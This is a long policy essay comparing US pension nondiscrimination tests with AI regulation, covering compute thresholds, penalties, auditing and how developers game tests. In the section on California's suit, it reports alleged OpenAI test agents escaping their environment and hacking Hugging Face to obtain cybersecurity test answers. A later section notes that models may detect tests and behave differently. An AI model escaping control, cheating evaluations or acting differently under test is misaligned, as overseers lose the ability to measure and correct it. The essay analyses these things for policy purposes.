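A severe penalty deters little if employers don't expect to face it. Suppose that losing the tax relief would cost a firm $500,000, but the IRS imposes this penalty on only one failing plan in a thousand. The expected cost of failing is then $500. If the IRS instead imposed a $10,000 penalty on one failing plan in five, the expected cost would be $2,000. An examiner who can impose only the larger penalty may also hesitate to call a borderline plan a failure.

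Real owners are more cautious than this arithmetic implies, since $500,000 might be most of their savings. The threat of disqualification also gives the IRS leverage in negotiations, and a correction can put money into workers' accounts, which disqualifying the plan would not. So combining a severe penalty with an easy way to avoid it seems to work reasonably well against carelessness.

Audits and penalties do nothing about plans designed to pass the test. The eight-person firm's new comparability plan gave two owners 92% of the money and passed. An examiner therefore had nothing to penalise, and only a change in the rules could stop such a plan.

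### How long the repairs took

The IRS approved cross-testing for single defined contribution plans in 1993. Orszag and Stein recount that shortly after firms began to exploit this, the Clinton administration asked Congress to outlaw the practice. Industry lobbyists got the restrictions removed from the pension reforms, which Congress passed in late 1994 as part of a trade bill.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
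|---|---|---|
| 1993 | IRS approves cross-testing for single defined contribution plans | |
| Late 1994 | Congress passes pension reforms without the proposed ban | 1 to 2 years |
| February 2000 | IRS asks for comments on new comparability plans | Over 5 years |
| October 2000 | IRS proposes the gateway | 8 months |
| June 2001 | Treasury issues the final rule | Almost 9 months |
| January 2002 | Gateway takes effect | 6 months |
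| January 2016 | IRS proposes to make business purpose part of the general test | 14 years |
| April 2016 | IRS announces that it will withdraw that part | 11 weeks |

Employers could therefore use the method for about eight years before they had to pay the gateway minimum. The eight-person firm saved $3,300 in each of those years. The IRS took only about 16 months to go from a request for comments to a final rule, and the longest wait came after the lobbyists had won in Congress.

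Delay tends to make a loophole harder to close, because more firms come to depend on it. Congress responded to the *Garland* decision about related companies within about a year, perhaps because few firms had yet reorganised to take advantage of it. The attempt to ban cross-testing also came early, but it failed against an industry that was already organised.

Even the quick part of this timetable would be too slow for AI rules. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability falls about elevenfold in 16 months. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations when a regulator first asked for comments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ when the rule became final, below even the European threshold.

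### Section 89, a test that employers refused to run

In 1986, Congress extended nondiscrimination testing to health insurance and some other benefits through section 89 of the tax code. One test required the average benefit for the rank and file to be at least 75% of the average for highly compensated employees. Another required the employer to offer 90% of the rank and file a benefit worth at least half as much as the best one available to any highly compensated employee. If a plan failed, its highly compensated members owed tax on the excess.

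A pension contribution is already a sum of money, but an employer had to value each health policy before comparing them. It also needed to know who worked part time. It could leave out workers who had cover elsewhere, such as through a spouse, but only if it collected sworn statements from them. The Treasury proposed detailed regulations in March 1989, after the tests had taken effect. Small businesses objected that gathering the data would cost more than any unfairness it revealed, and Congress repealed section 89 retroactively in November 1989.

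Congress repealed Section 89 three years after enacting it and less than a year after it took effect. The pension tests are at least as complicated, but they have survived. One likely reason is that much of their complexity gives employers choices, which consultants earn fees by exploiting. Section 89 gave employers far more work than advantage, so hardly anyone defended it. For an AI rule, this suggests keeping the cost of data collection low and being suspicious when companies subject to a complicated test are eager to keep it.

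### What an AI developer can lose

American penalties for AI developers, by contrast, are too small. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework, or fails to publish or report what the act requires, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Such a developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

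A single $1 million penalty would do little to deter a developer that saved $40 million a year by staying just below a capability threshold. But a prosecutor can seek a fine of that size without threatening to destroy the company. The total penalty then depends largely on whether the state counts a broken commitment as one violation or as one for each day or each model.

Someone also has to establish that a violation took place. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). A company that writes its own framework has an advantage in arguing about what the framework means.

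SB 53 did not cover a much more serious event that July. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure rule. OpenAI itself revealed the incident and later asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the 10²⁶ threshold for this gap, but lowering it might not have been enough, because SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

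### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI under two much older laws, neither of which depends on a number of computing operations. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

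California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

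If so, this was cheating on a capability test by breaking into the place that held the answers. Pension plan tests don't face this risk from the plan itself, because a plan can't act on its own.

The state also complains about how much OpenAI disclosed. Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has said that it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect its customers' data.

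The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a business misled, and a million misled customers would bring the total to $5 billion. Depending on how the court counts violations, the same conduct could therefore cost OpenAI almost nothing, or it could cost more than the penalties under any AI-specific American law.

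Court orders may matter more than either figure. The state has asked the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits filed a suit under the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order but not civil penalties, which only public prosecutors can seek under that law. Private plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm is a risk to everyone.

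Suits of this kind work somewhat like a purpose rule because they reach conduct that no threshold covers. They also come late and punish broken assurances, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less. SB 53 limits that response by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but it does not specify how demanding the framework must be.

### Who does the checking

Without outside inspection, a prosecutor learns mostly what a company chooses to reveal or a victim happens to notice. In 2026, California enacted two AI auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system that includes independent verification organisations. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia already had such laws. Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators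 and assessors.

State recognition could exclude incompetent auditors, but it would not by itself make the rest independent. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a different one the next year. Pension consultants have the same relationship with employers, and Lowell's remark that an expert can nearly always get a company's plans through the tests described good service to the employer. A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on developers. It would have to find enough qualified people who did not already work for a developer, which may be harder than raising the money.

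The deepest access so far comes from private agreements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

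Even this access has limits. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October report, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about material they cannot see, though this is still much better than relying on Anthropic's judgement.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a government, which can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR can publish an alarming report but cannot make anyone act on it. A law could keep the access while giving evaluators a right to report to a regulator without redactions and requiring a developer to explain publicly if it ends an agreement early.

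### How many models would a fixed line catch?

Legislators who set a compute threshold have to decide whether it will ever change. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed a fixed threshold. They projected that global AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among larger and smaller models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

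| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

A regulator that could examine 20 models a year would fall behind with either line, because more new models cross it each year. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving line, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for this line stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, though the 90% range runs from 6 to 35.

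The forecast assumes that developers will keep putting the same proportion of their growing compute into larger training runs. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations gives reason to doubt this, at least for the upper line. But the figures may be too low, because the database that Kumar and Manning used leaves out many less prominent models, and they did not count models that one company adapts from another's.

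### Two trends that pull the line apart

Erben and colleagues, in a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposed a method for adjusting the EU's line. The regulator first decides how many models to examine closely, and they suggest the 10 to 20 most advanced. It then sets the line so that about that many models will still be above it at the end of the review period. Training runs are growing four- to fivefold a year, so a line that has to last six months should allow for a doubling in their size. The regulator also tracks the models above the line, and if they repeatedly prove harmless, the line is probably too low.

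Erben and colleagues therefore recommended raising the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, so that a regulator with limited staff could concentrate on the frontier. Anthropic has been asking American legislators to lower their threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ for large developers because it wants the law to keep covering models that have become dangerous with less compute.

These purposes lead to very different results. In an invented example, the largest training run starts at 10²⁷ operations and grows 4.5-fold a year, while efficiency improves sixfold a year.

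| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Fixed line | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Line at a tenth of the largest run | 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Line that falls as efficiency improves | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

After two years the two moving lines differ by a factor of more than 700. The rising line keeps the regulator's workload steady but does not cover models that would have been at the frontier two years earlier. That is acceptable only if society has learned to cope with those models by then, as Erben and colleagues think it sometimes will. The falling line stays at the same level of capability, but it would eventually cover very many developers.

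David Sacks and Anthropic were also arguing about this in October 2026. Sacks said that a bill written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress, which sets the line at 10²⁵ operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He is right that a fixed line catches more models each year, but 165 models by the end of 2028, many from the same few developers, would cover far less than most of Silicon Valley. The line also misses more models each year, as Anthropic correctly argues.

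### Who moves it?

Pension law adjusts some of its thresholds automatically for the cost of living. The pay threshold for highly compensated employees started at $80,000, had reached $85,000 when Orszag and Stein wrote, and was $160,000 in 2026. These increases don't require new legislation, and no employer can influence the cost-of-living figures that determine them.

AI has no comparable outside index. If the line is a tenth of the largest known training run, a company that discloses a run of 10²⁸ operations raises the line to 10²⁷, which would free its own smaller models from the rules. A developer could also hide a large run to keep the line low and burden its rivals. If the line were based on an average of several developers' runs, calculated by an independent body, it would be harder to manipulate, but a handful of companies would still produce all the data.

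Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent regulator that reviews the threshold continuously. It could respond to a sudden breakthrough, and its staff would build expertise that a committee convened only occasionally would lack. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this would make planning harder for developers, and suggest publishing projected ranges. They warn that developers could still time their disclosures to influence the regulator.

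The history of cross-testing somewhat supports this preference. The IRS produced the gateway in 16 months after Congress had failed to act. But the IRS had created the problem by approving the method in 1993, and in 2016 it abandoned its next fix within weeks. A regulator acts faster than a legislature, whether it is tightening a rule or retreating because an industry wants it to.

The default when nobody acts may matter as much as who has the power to act. From 1994 to 2000, cross-testing stayed in place unless someone acted, so its defenders only had to prevent a decision. An AI law could move the line automatically each year unless the regulator published reasons for keeping it. Those who wanted to keep an outdated line would then have to argue for it. The automatic move would still have to go in the right direction, which depends on whether the aim is a steady workload or a steady level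 of capability.

### Companies that change their own thresholds

A company can change its own safety framework much faster than a regulator can change a rule. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a critical statement cited this decision against the company that November.

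The argument for the change is serious. A developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose a great deal while making the world little safer, and a promise that a company no longer expects to keep is misleading. But the promise was supposed to bind the company exactly when stopping became expensive, and competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023.

SB 53 permits such changes. A large developer that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is better than requiring no disclosure, but it lets a company see a model's test results, loosen the threshold and explain itself afterwards. Pension law is stricter. An employer may make its plan less generous in future, but cannot take back pensions that employees have already earned.

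A similar rule for AI would let a company tighten its thresholds at once but apply any loosened threshold only to models whose training had not yet begun. A developer whose model turned out to be more dangerous than expected would then have to meet the standard it had announced before it knew the result. The rule would work best for numerical thresholds, since a company can reinterpret a vague phrase without changing the wording.

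## What the pension tests achieved, and where AI differs

Congress applied the nondiscrimination tests to the whole country at once, so nobody can compare tested plans with similar untested ones. Researchers have had to look for indirect signs that the tests raised ordinary workers' benefits. They have found that benefits are more equal than wages within firms, but the differences between firms are large and growing.

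### When it pays to subsidise the staff

Mitchell, Utkus and Yang (2005), in *Dimensions of 401(k) Plan Design*, studied 507 plans covering 740,000 employees in 2001. They concluded that employers used 401(k) plans mainly to pay people in a lightly taxed form, within the limits set by the tests. Employers made their plans generous to appeal to better-paid workers, but needed everyone else to save too in order to pass the tests. In 2001 an employee could save up to $10,500, and the test counted no more than $170,000 of anyone's pay. A manager on $170,000 or more who saved the maximum therefore had a savings rate of 6.18%. If every highly compensated employee had that rate, the rank and file had to average at least 4.18%.

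An employer can raise that average by contributing to its staff's accounts, but this is worthwhile only for some firms. Brady (2007), in *Pension nondiscrimination rules and the incentive to cross subsidize employees*, calculated a hypothetical firm's incentive to subsidise its low-paid workers, then varied its pay, savings and matching contributions. He found that a standard 401(k) plan creates this incentive only if a firm has relatively few low-paid workers for each high-paid one.

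For example, suppose a manager on $200,000 wants to save another 1% of her pay, and the tax advantage is worth $500 to her. To raise her limit by one percentage point, the firm puts an extra 1% of pay, or $400, into the account of each clerk on $40,000. If the clerks accept $300 less in wages in return, each one costs the firm $100. The firm breaks even with five clerks per manager. With 20, it would spend $2,000 to give the manager a $500 benefit.

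Brady thought many firms might have few enough low-paid workers for this to pay off, but that those firms probably employed only a small share of the workforce. He worked for the fund industry's trade association, which has an interest in simpler rules, and he acknowledged that only data on real firms could settle the question.

The answer also depends on how much in wages the clerks will give up for the contribution. Toder and Smith (2011) note in *Do Low-Income Workers Benefit from 401(k) Plans?* that economists often assume workers pay for employer contributions through lower wages. But low-income workers get little tax benefit from a retirement plan and may prefer the money now, so they may not give up a full dollar of wages for each dollar contributed. If the clerks in the example did accept $400 less in wages, the subsidy would cost the firm nothing, but the clerks' total pay would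 be no higher.

### More equal inside firms

Carrington, McCue and Pierce (2002), in *Nondiscrimination rules and the distribution of fringe benefits*, found patterns consistent with the tests limiting benefit inequality within firms. They also noted that a firm can get around the tests by moving workers with unusual benefits into part-time or seasonal jobs, which some of the calculations leave out.

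Ouimet and Tate (2023) used more detailed data in *Firms with Benefits?*, from a government survey of what employers spent on each full-time job between 2004 and 2014. Their retirement sample covered about 12,000 private firms. They divided the variation in each kind of pay into differences between jobs at the same firm and differences between firms.

| | Within firms | Between firms |
|---|---|---|
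| Retirement benefits | 14% | 86% |
| Paid leave | 27% | 73% |
| Wages | 41% | 59% |

If every firm gave all its workers the same benefit but some firms were more generous than others, the figure in the last column would be 100%. Retirement benefits come closest to 100%, as one would expect if the nondiscrimination tests worked, since they are the only item in the table that the tests cover.

It is not proof, because firms also standardise benefits to save on administration and to seem fair. Paid leave is a useful comparison because both reasons apply to it but the tests do not. But more than a quarter of the jobs in the sample had no retirement benefit. In a firm with no plan, retirement benefits do not differ between workers, so some of the 86% probably reflects which firms have plans.

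Benefits can also become more equal if managers get less and clerks get no more than before. Ouimet and Tate found some evidence that clerks gain, but it comes from health insurance, where the rules are partly similar. A job's health benefits were about 11.5% higher if the firm had highly paid workers in an unrelated division, after allowing for the job's own pay, occupation and industry.

However, firms with generous health benefits also tended to lose more low-paid workers than they hired, while their number of high-paid workers grew. A firm that doesn't want to give its cleaners the same benefits as its engineers can hire a cleaning company. The cleaners then drop out of the firm's figures, which makes its benefits look more equal.

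### Every firm passes, but the country fails

*Rebalancing Retirement* (Curtis, Strine and Webber, 2025) estimates that if all American 401(k) plans were a single plan, it would fail the nondiscrimination test. This can happen even if every employer complies, because each firm compares its highly paid staff only with its other staff. In this invented example, a consultancy and a supermarket both pass the 401(k) savings test.

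| | Consultancy | Supermarket | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-and-file employees | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Their average savings rate | 8% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Limit for highly compensated employees | 10% | 2% | 5.4% |
| Highly compensated employees | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Their average savings rate | 10% | 2% | 9.3% |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Ouimet and Tate found that the variance in retirement benefits between employers rose by 50% from 2004 to 2019, compared with 7% for wages.

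Curtis and colleagues calculate from Treasury figures for 2017 that more than half of the tax benefit from defined contribution plans goes to the top tenth of earners. The benefit is worth about $86 a year to someone just below the middle of the income distribution and about $3,100 to someone near the top. These figures include people whose employers offer no plan, and no test of an existing plan could help them.

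Curtis and colleagues also blame the safe harbours. One lets an employer skip the savings test if it fully matches the first 3% of pay that an employee saves and half of the next 2%. A clerk on $30,000 who saves 5% gets a match of $1,200, while a manager on $200,000 who also saves 5% gets $8,000. Employees who save nothing get no match, and a study commissioned by the fund company Vanguard found that 22% of workers offered a match did not contribute. Curtis and colleagues would cap matches in dollars instead of as a percentage of pay.

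They conclude that the tests "have little bite". That is a fair description of who gets the money, but the gap might have been wider without the tests.

### Would stricter tests close plans?

As in the debate over the gateway, the industry usually argues that strict rules will make small firms drop their plans. CEI, a free-market think tank, goes further in its *Testimony Submitted to the Working Group*, urging policymakers to discard the remaining burdensome requirements instead of clarifying them or adding safe harbours. In contrast, AARP, which represents older Americans, argues in *Top-Heavy and Nondiscrimination Rules* for strengthening the top-heavy rules and reviewing whether the safe harbours bring in lower-paid workers.

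The industry's main evidence was the actuaries' survey of 2000, with its estimate that 50% of small firms would do so. Orszag and Stein objected to the survey's reliance on actuaries' guesses. They also noticed that the published summary of this internet survey left out the answers to some questions, and suspected that those answers might not have supported the actuaries' position.

The survey also reported that 49% of the plans contributed at least 5% of pay. Orszag and Stein thought this figure included the owners. If so, it shows very little about the staff. In the eight-person firm described earlier, contributions came to 14% of total payroll, but each worker received only 3%.

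Even if the 50% figure was right, ordinary workers as a group might still have gained from a stricter test. Suppose half of a set of similar firms closed their plans and the other half raised their workers' contributions from 3% of pay to 7%. The average would rise from 3% to 3.5%, but half the workers would get nothing, and a regulator might reasonably hesitate to cause that. Orszag and Stein wanted a study that also counted what workers had already lost when firms replaced ordinary plans with new comparability plans.

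National figures do not settle the argument either. Holden, Brady and Hadley (2006), in the *Appendix* to a history of 401(k) plans, report that 39% of private-sector workers took part in a retirement plan in 1987 and 42% in 2005. Congress tightened the tests in 1986 and began to simplify them in 1996. Participation reached 47% in 2000, but jobs and the stock market also did well in the late 1990s. Holden and colleagues suggest that some firms respond to the tests by paying ordinary workers more, while others cut benefits for the highly paid, change very little or offer no plan. The national average could stay steady while firms responded in all four ways.

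The tests can also be an expensive way to help people. Orszag and Stein considered a small firm using both a defined benefit plan and a cross-tested plan, under higher limits that Congress was then considering. The firm could put away more than $150,000 a year for a 55-year-old while giving a 25-year-old clerk about $2,000. They estimated that the tax relief would cost the government over $40,000, twenty times what the clerk received. This was an extreme case, but it supports their suggestion that matching workers' savings directly might be cheaper. Congress has since adopted a version of this idea. From 2027, the government will add 50 cents for each dollar of the first $2,000 that an eligible worker saves in a year.

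### Executive plans outside the tests

A company can also give its managers a pension that the tests do not cover, called a "top hat" plan. The company promises to pay selected managers or highly paid employees later, but any money it sets aside remains within reach of its creditors. The employee pays no tax until the money arrives, but the company gets no deduction until then and pays tax on any investment income in the meantime.

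Managers may lose the money in a top hat plan if their employer goes bankrupt, and this risk used to limit the plans' appeal. But *The Executive Compensation Threat to Retirement* (Wiedenbeck and Stein, 2022) describes how the plans have spread from top executives to middle managers, who have less power to negotiate protection.

A tax change has made the plans more attractive. Since 2018, corporations have paid a flat 21% on their income, while the top rate on an individual's investment income is 40.8%. If an investment earns 6% interest, the company keeps 4.7% after tax, but a top-rate employee who held it personally would keep 3.6%. Over 20 years, $100,000 would grow to about $252,000 if the company held it and $201,000 if the employee did.

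An ordinary retirement plan is even better for the employee, because its investments grow untaxed. However, the employer decides which plans to offer, and a top hat plan lets it reward managers without contributing for anyone else. Nearly all firms with a top hat plan also have an ordinary one, so top hat plans have not replaced ordinary plans. Wiedenbeck and Stein worry that firms will expand their top hat plans, which are not tested for fairness, when they might otherwise have improved the ordinary plans, which are.

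Tightening the tests could make this worse unless Congress also narrowed the exemption. Similarly, when a rule applies only to released models, AI developers can keep their best models for internal use.

### Where AI differs

**Opting out.** An employer that dislikes the nondiscrimination tests can give up the tax relief and offer no plan, which is why the actuaries' 50% figure worried regulators. An AI law can bind every developer above its thresholds, including those that want nothing from the government. If a strict test makes a developer abandon a dangerous model, the public is safer, whereas a clerk whose employer closes its plan is worse off. This weakens the case for lenient tests. The lesson about designing to the test applies more strongly to AI, because a developer that has already paid to train a model would lose much more by abandoning it than an employer would by dropping its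 plan. Strict tests still do harm if they block useful models that were safe.

**Correcting mistakes.** If a pension plan fails, the employer can usually put more money into its workers' accounts. The payment may be late, but it repairs most of the harm. Nobody can do the same after a model has helped someone start an epidemic. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in twenty. If developers submit ten dangerous models, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through. An error rate that would be tolerable for pensions could therefore be disastrous for AI. Making tests hard to game matters even more for AI than for pensions, because a regulator cannot wait for a loophole to cause harm before closing it. The difference is smaller for a biased hiring tool, whose maker can correct it and compensate the people it rejected.

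A retirement plan's contribution rate should come out the same whichever accountant calculates it from the payroll records, but two teams testing the same AI model may get different scores. An employer generally has to pay somebody more to improve a plan's result, as the ten-person firm did when it gave its clerks 20% of pay. An AI developer may be able to improve a result without benefiting anyone, by changing the test conditions.

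The projected pension, which depends on an assumed investment return, is the part of pension testing most like measuring capability. It also allowed the eight-person firm to give its owners 92% of the money. The difficulty of measuring capability therefore strengthens the warning about design, but weakens the case for relying on a single exact number, as the pension tests do.

**Reacting to the test.** An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a pension plan cannot do. People design pension plans, and they leave documents that an investigator can read. A model might distort its own result without anyone at the company intending it, and a penalty for deliberate manipulation would not deter that. The lesson that a pass can mislead therefore applies even more strongly to AI, but the pension repairs are much less useful. Minimum safeguards still help, but a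 rule about the developer's purpose may not cover a distortion that nobody intended.

**Speed.** The lesson that repairs come too late applies more strongly to AI, because a test could go out of date long before a repair as slow as the gateway arrived. Elaborate designs for gaming a test may be somewhat less of a danger, since pension consultants needed years to refine and sell theirs, and an AI threshold may stop being useful before anyone games it.

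Speed also helps regulators, because an AI rule can produce evidence within a year or two, while the final test of a pension rule is what workers have to live on decades later. Illinois, for example, will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, and researchers could compare the same companies' safety reports before and after. They would need to start collecting the reports before the audits begin and account for whatever else changed in AI between the two periods.

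## Building an AI deployment test: a model and a worked example

How far a developer can game a threshold depends on what passing is worth, what it costs to move the score, and what the developer expects to pay if an auditor finds out. A small model with these three amounts is enough to compare the main repairs. All numbers in the model and the draft rule that follows are illustrative.

### A line at 20

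Suppose an AI system has a true risk *r*, and an honest test gives it a score of *r*. The developer may release the system if it scores 20 or less. Release is worth 10 units to the developer, where a unit is $4 million. The developer can lower the score without making the system safer, for example by training it on questions like those in the test. This costs 2 units per point.

A developer will spend up to 10 on a release worth 10, so it can afford to remove five points. Systems with a true risk of up to 25 therefore pass, counting those whose developers only break even. The gap between the line and the riskiest system that passes is

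gap = (value of passing − expected penalty) ÷ cost of removing one point

With no penalty, the gap is 10 ÷ 2, or five points.

### Tightening the line

The regulator could move the line to 15. Developers can still remove five points, so a system with a true risk of 20 just passes and no riskier system is released. The regulator wanted this result, but some developers of safe systems now have to game the test to pass. A developer whose system has a true risk of 18 has to spend 6 to remove three points, and if it refuses, its safe system fails. If true risks are spread evenly between 15 and 20, these developers spend an average of 5 each, half of what release is worth to them.

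The computer science paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies this repair in general form. It describes a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other sees the rule and can change what it measures, at a cost. Its example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which leads parents to fill the attic with books nobody reads. The paper proves that a shifted threshold is close to the best possible rule if costs are "separable", meaning that each position can be given a number and the cost of moving between two positions is the difference between their numbers. The model's cost of 2 a point fits this description. For costs in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

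Their result assumes that the rule-maker knows the costs and cares only about classifying people correctly, so the 5 that each safe developer wastes would not count against the rule.

Economists arrived at the same repair by asking which test works best when people can secretly falsify its inputs. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) show that the best test sets a stricter standard than the regulator really wants and lets those who comply reach it by faking. They call this "productive falsification". Their proof assumes that a bigger lie costs more, that one large lie costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it, and, roughly, that faking a better result is harder than faking a worse one.

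The repair fails when faking costs too little. If the lowest possible score is 0, a system with a true risk of 20 has to fake a 20-point drop to reach it. At 0.4 a point, that costs only 8, so even a pass line at 0 would not keep out slightly riskier systems. The best test in Perez-Richet and Skreta's theory then approves some unsafe systems at random, so that their developers have less reason to fake. Their formula could give a system with a true risk of 21 a 16% chance of approval. Regulators are unlikely to approve dangerous systems at random, so they need a different repair. If faking costs nothing, the test provides no information unless the regulator can detect the faking.

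Gaming a test also costs some developers more than others. A developer that pays 1 a point can take ten points off its risk score, so a line at 15 admits its system with a true risk of 25. A developer that pays 5 a point can take off only two, so its safe system, with a true risk of 18, scores 16 and fails. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarises work by Frankel, Kartik and Ball on this problem, in which a score reflects both someone's underlying quality and their skill at gaming. Tightening the line makes skill at gaming more valuable.

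### Penalising manipulation

Suppose instead that the line stays at 20 and a developer that games the test has a 10% chance of losing 80, including the value of the release. The expected penalty is 8, so the developer would spend at most 2 on removing points, and the gap falls to one point. Safe developers lose nothing unless the auditor wrongly accuses them.

A penalty can also make systems safer. Suppose it costs a developer 3 per point to reduce a system's true risk and 2 per point to fake a reduction. If the true risk is 23 and there is no penalty, the developer fakes the three-point reduction it needs for 6 instead of making a real one for 9. With the penalty, faking costs 14, so the developer makes the real reduction and still comes out ahead by 1.

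*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an example with a loan applicant. Faking an asset figure costs the applicant 0.2, getting caught costs another 2, and earning a genuine credential costs 0.6. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The model assumes that applicants know the chance of detection in advance and that this chance depends on which facts they fake, not on how much they exaggerate.

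In that model, behaviour depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the loss, so a 50% chance of losing 16 deters gaming as well as a 10% chance of losing 80. The two are not equally good for society, because auditors make mistakes, and a small developer might survive a wrongful penalty of 16 but not one of 80. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a party that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare, severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent, milder ones. Because false accusations do harm, they also recommend no more auditing than it takes to deter gaming. If some people have less to lose than others, the best policy may allow a little gaming.

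California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals 0.25 in the model's units. Even if the state caught every developer that gamed the test and fined it once, the gap would shrink only from 5 points to about 4.9.

### Replacing the line with a slope

As with the stepped safeguards described earlier, the regulator can spread the reward for passing over several points. Suppose the required safeguards cost nothing at a score of 15, and their cost rises evenly to 10 at a score of 25. Removing a point then saves the developer 1 but still costs 2, so the developer no longer gains from gaming the test.

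The table compares the four rules for three systems, leaving aside real improvements in safety.

| True risk | Line at 20 | Line at 15 | Line at 20 with an expected penalty of 8 | Safeguards rising from 15 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Passes honestly | Removes 3 points for 6 | Passes honestly | Released with safeguards costing 3 |
| 23 | Removes 3 points for 6 | Stays out | Stays out | Released with safeguards costing 8 |
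| 26 | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |

The slope allows the deployment of a system with a true risk of 23, though with heavy safeguards. It also gives developers no incentive to make real safety improvements, since they would spend 3 for a gain worth 1.

If someone finds a trick that removes points for 0.5 each, every developer with a true risk between 15 and 35 gains by faking its score down to 15. That includes developers between 15 and 20, which had no reason to game the original line. Adding an expected penalty of 8 to the slope would stop this, because none of them would gain more than 5 from the trick.

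With reliable detection, the regulator could also make the slope steeper. If the cost of the safeguards rose from zero at 18.5 to its full amount at 21.5, each point would be worth 3.3, more than the 3 that a point of real improvement costs. The penalty would still make gaming unprofitable. But if detection failed, the steep slope would work much like the original line, so a regulator unsure of its auditors should choose the gentler slope.

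Weak rewards also help when part of the job is hard to measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. A bonus for speed draws effort away from care. They prove that the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Their proof assumes that the job is worthless without care, that the builder can move effort freely between the two tasks and will do some work without extra pay, and that any bonus is proportional to measured performance.

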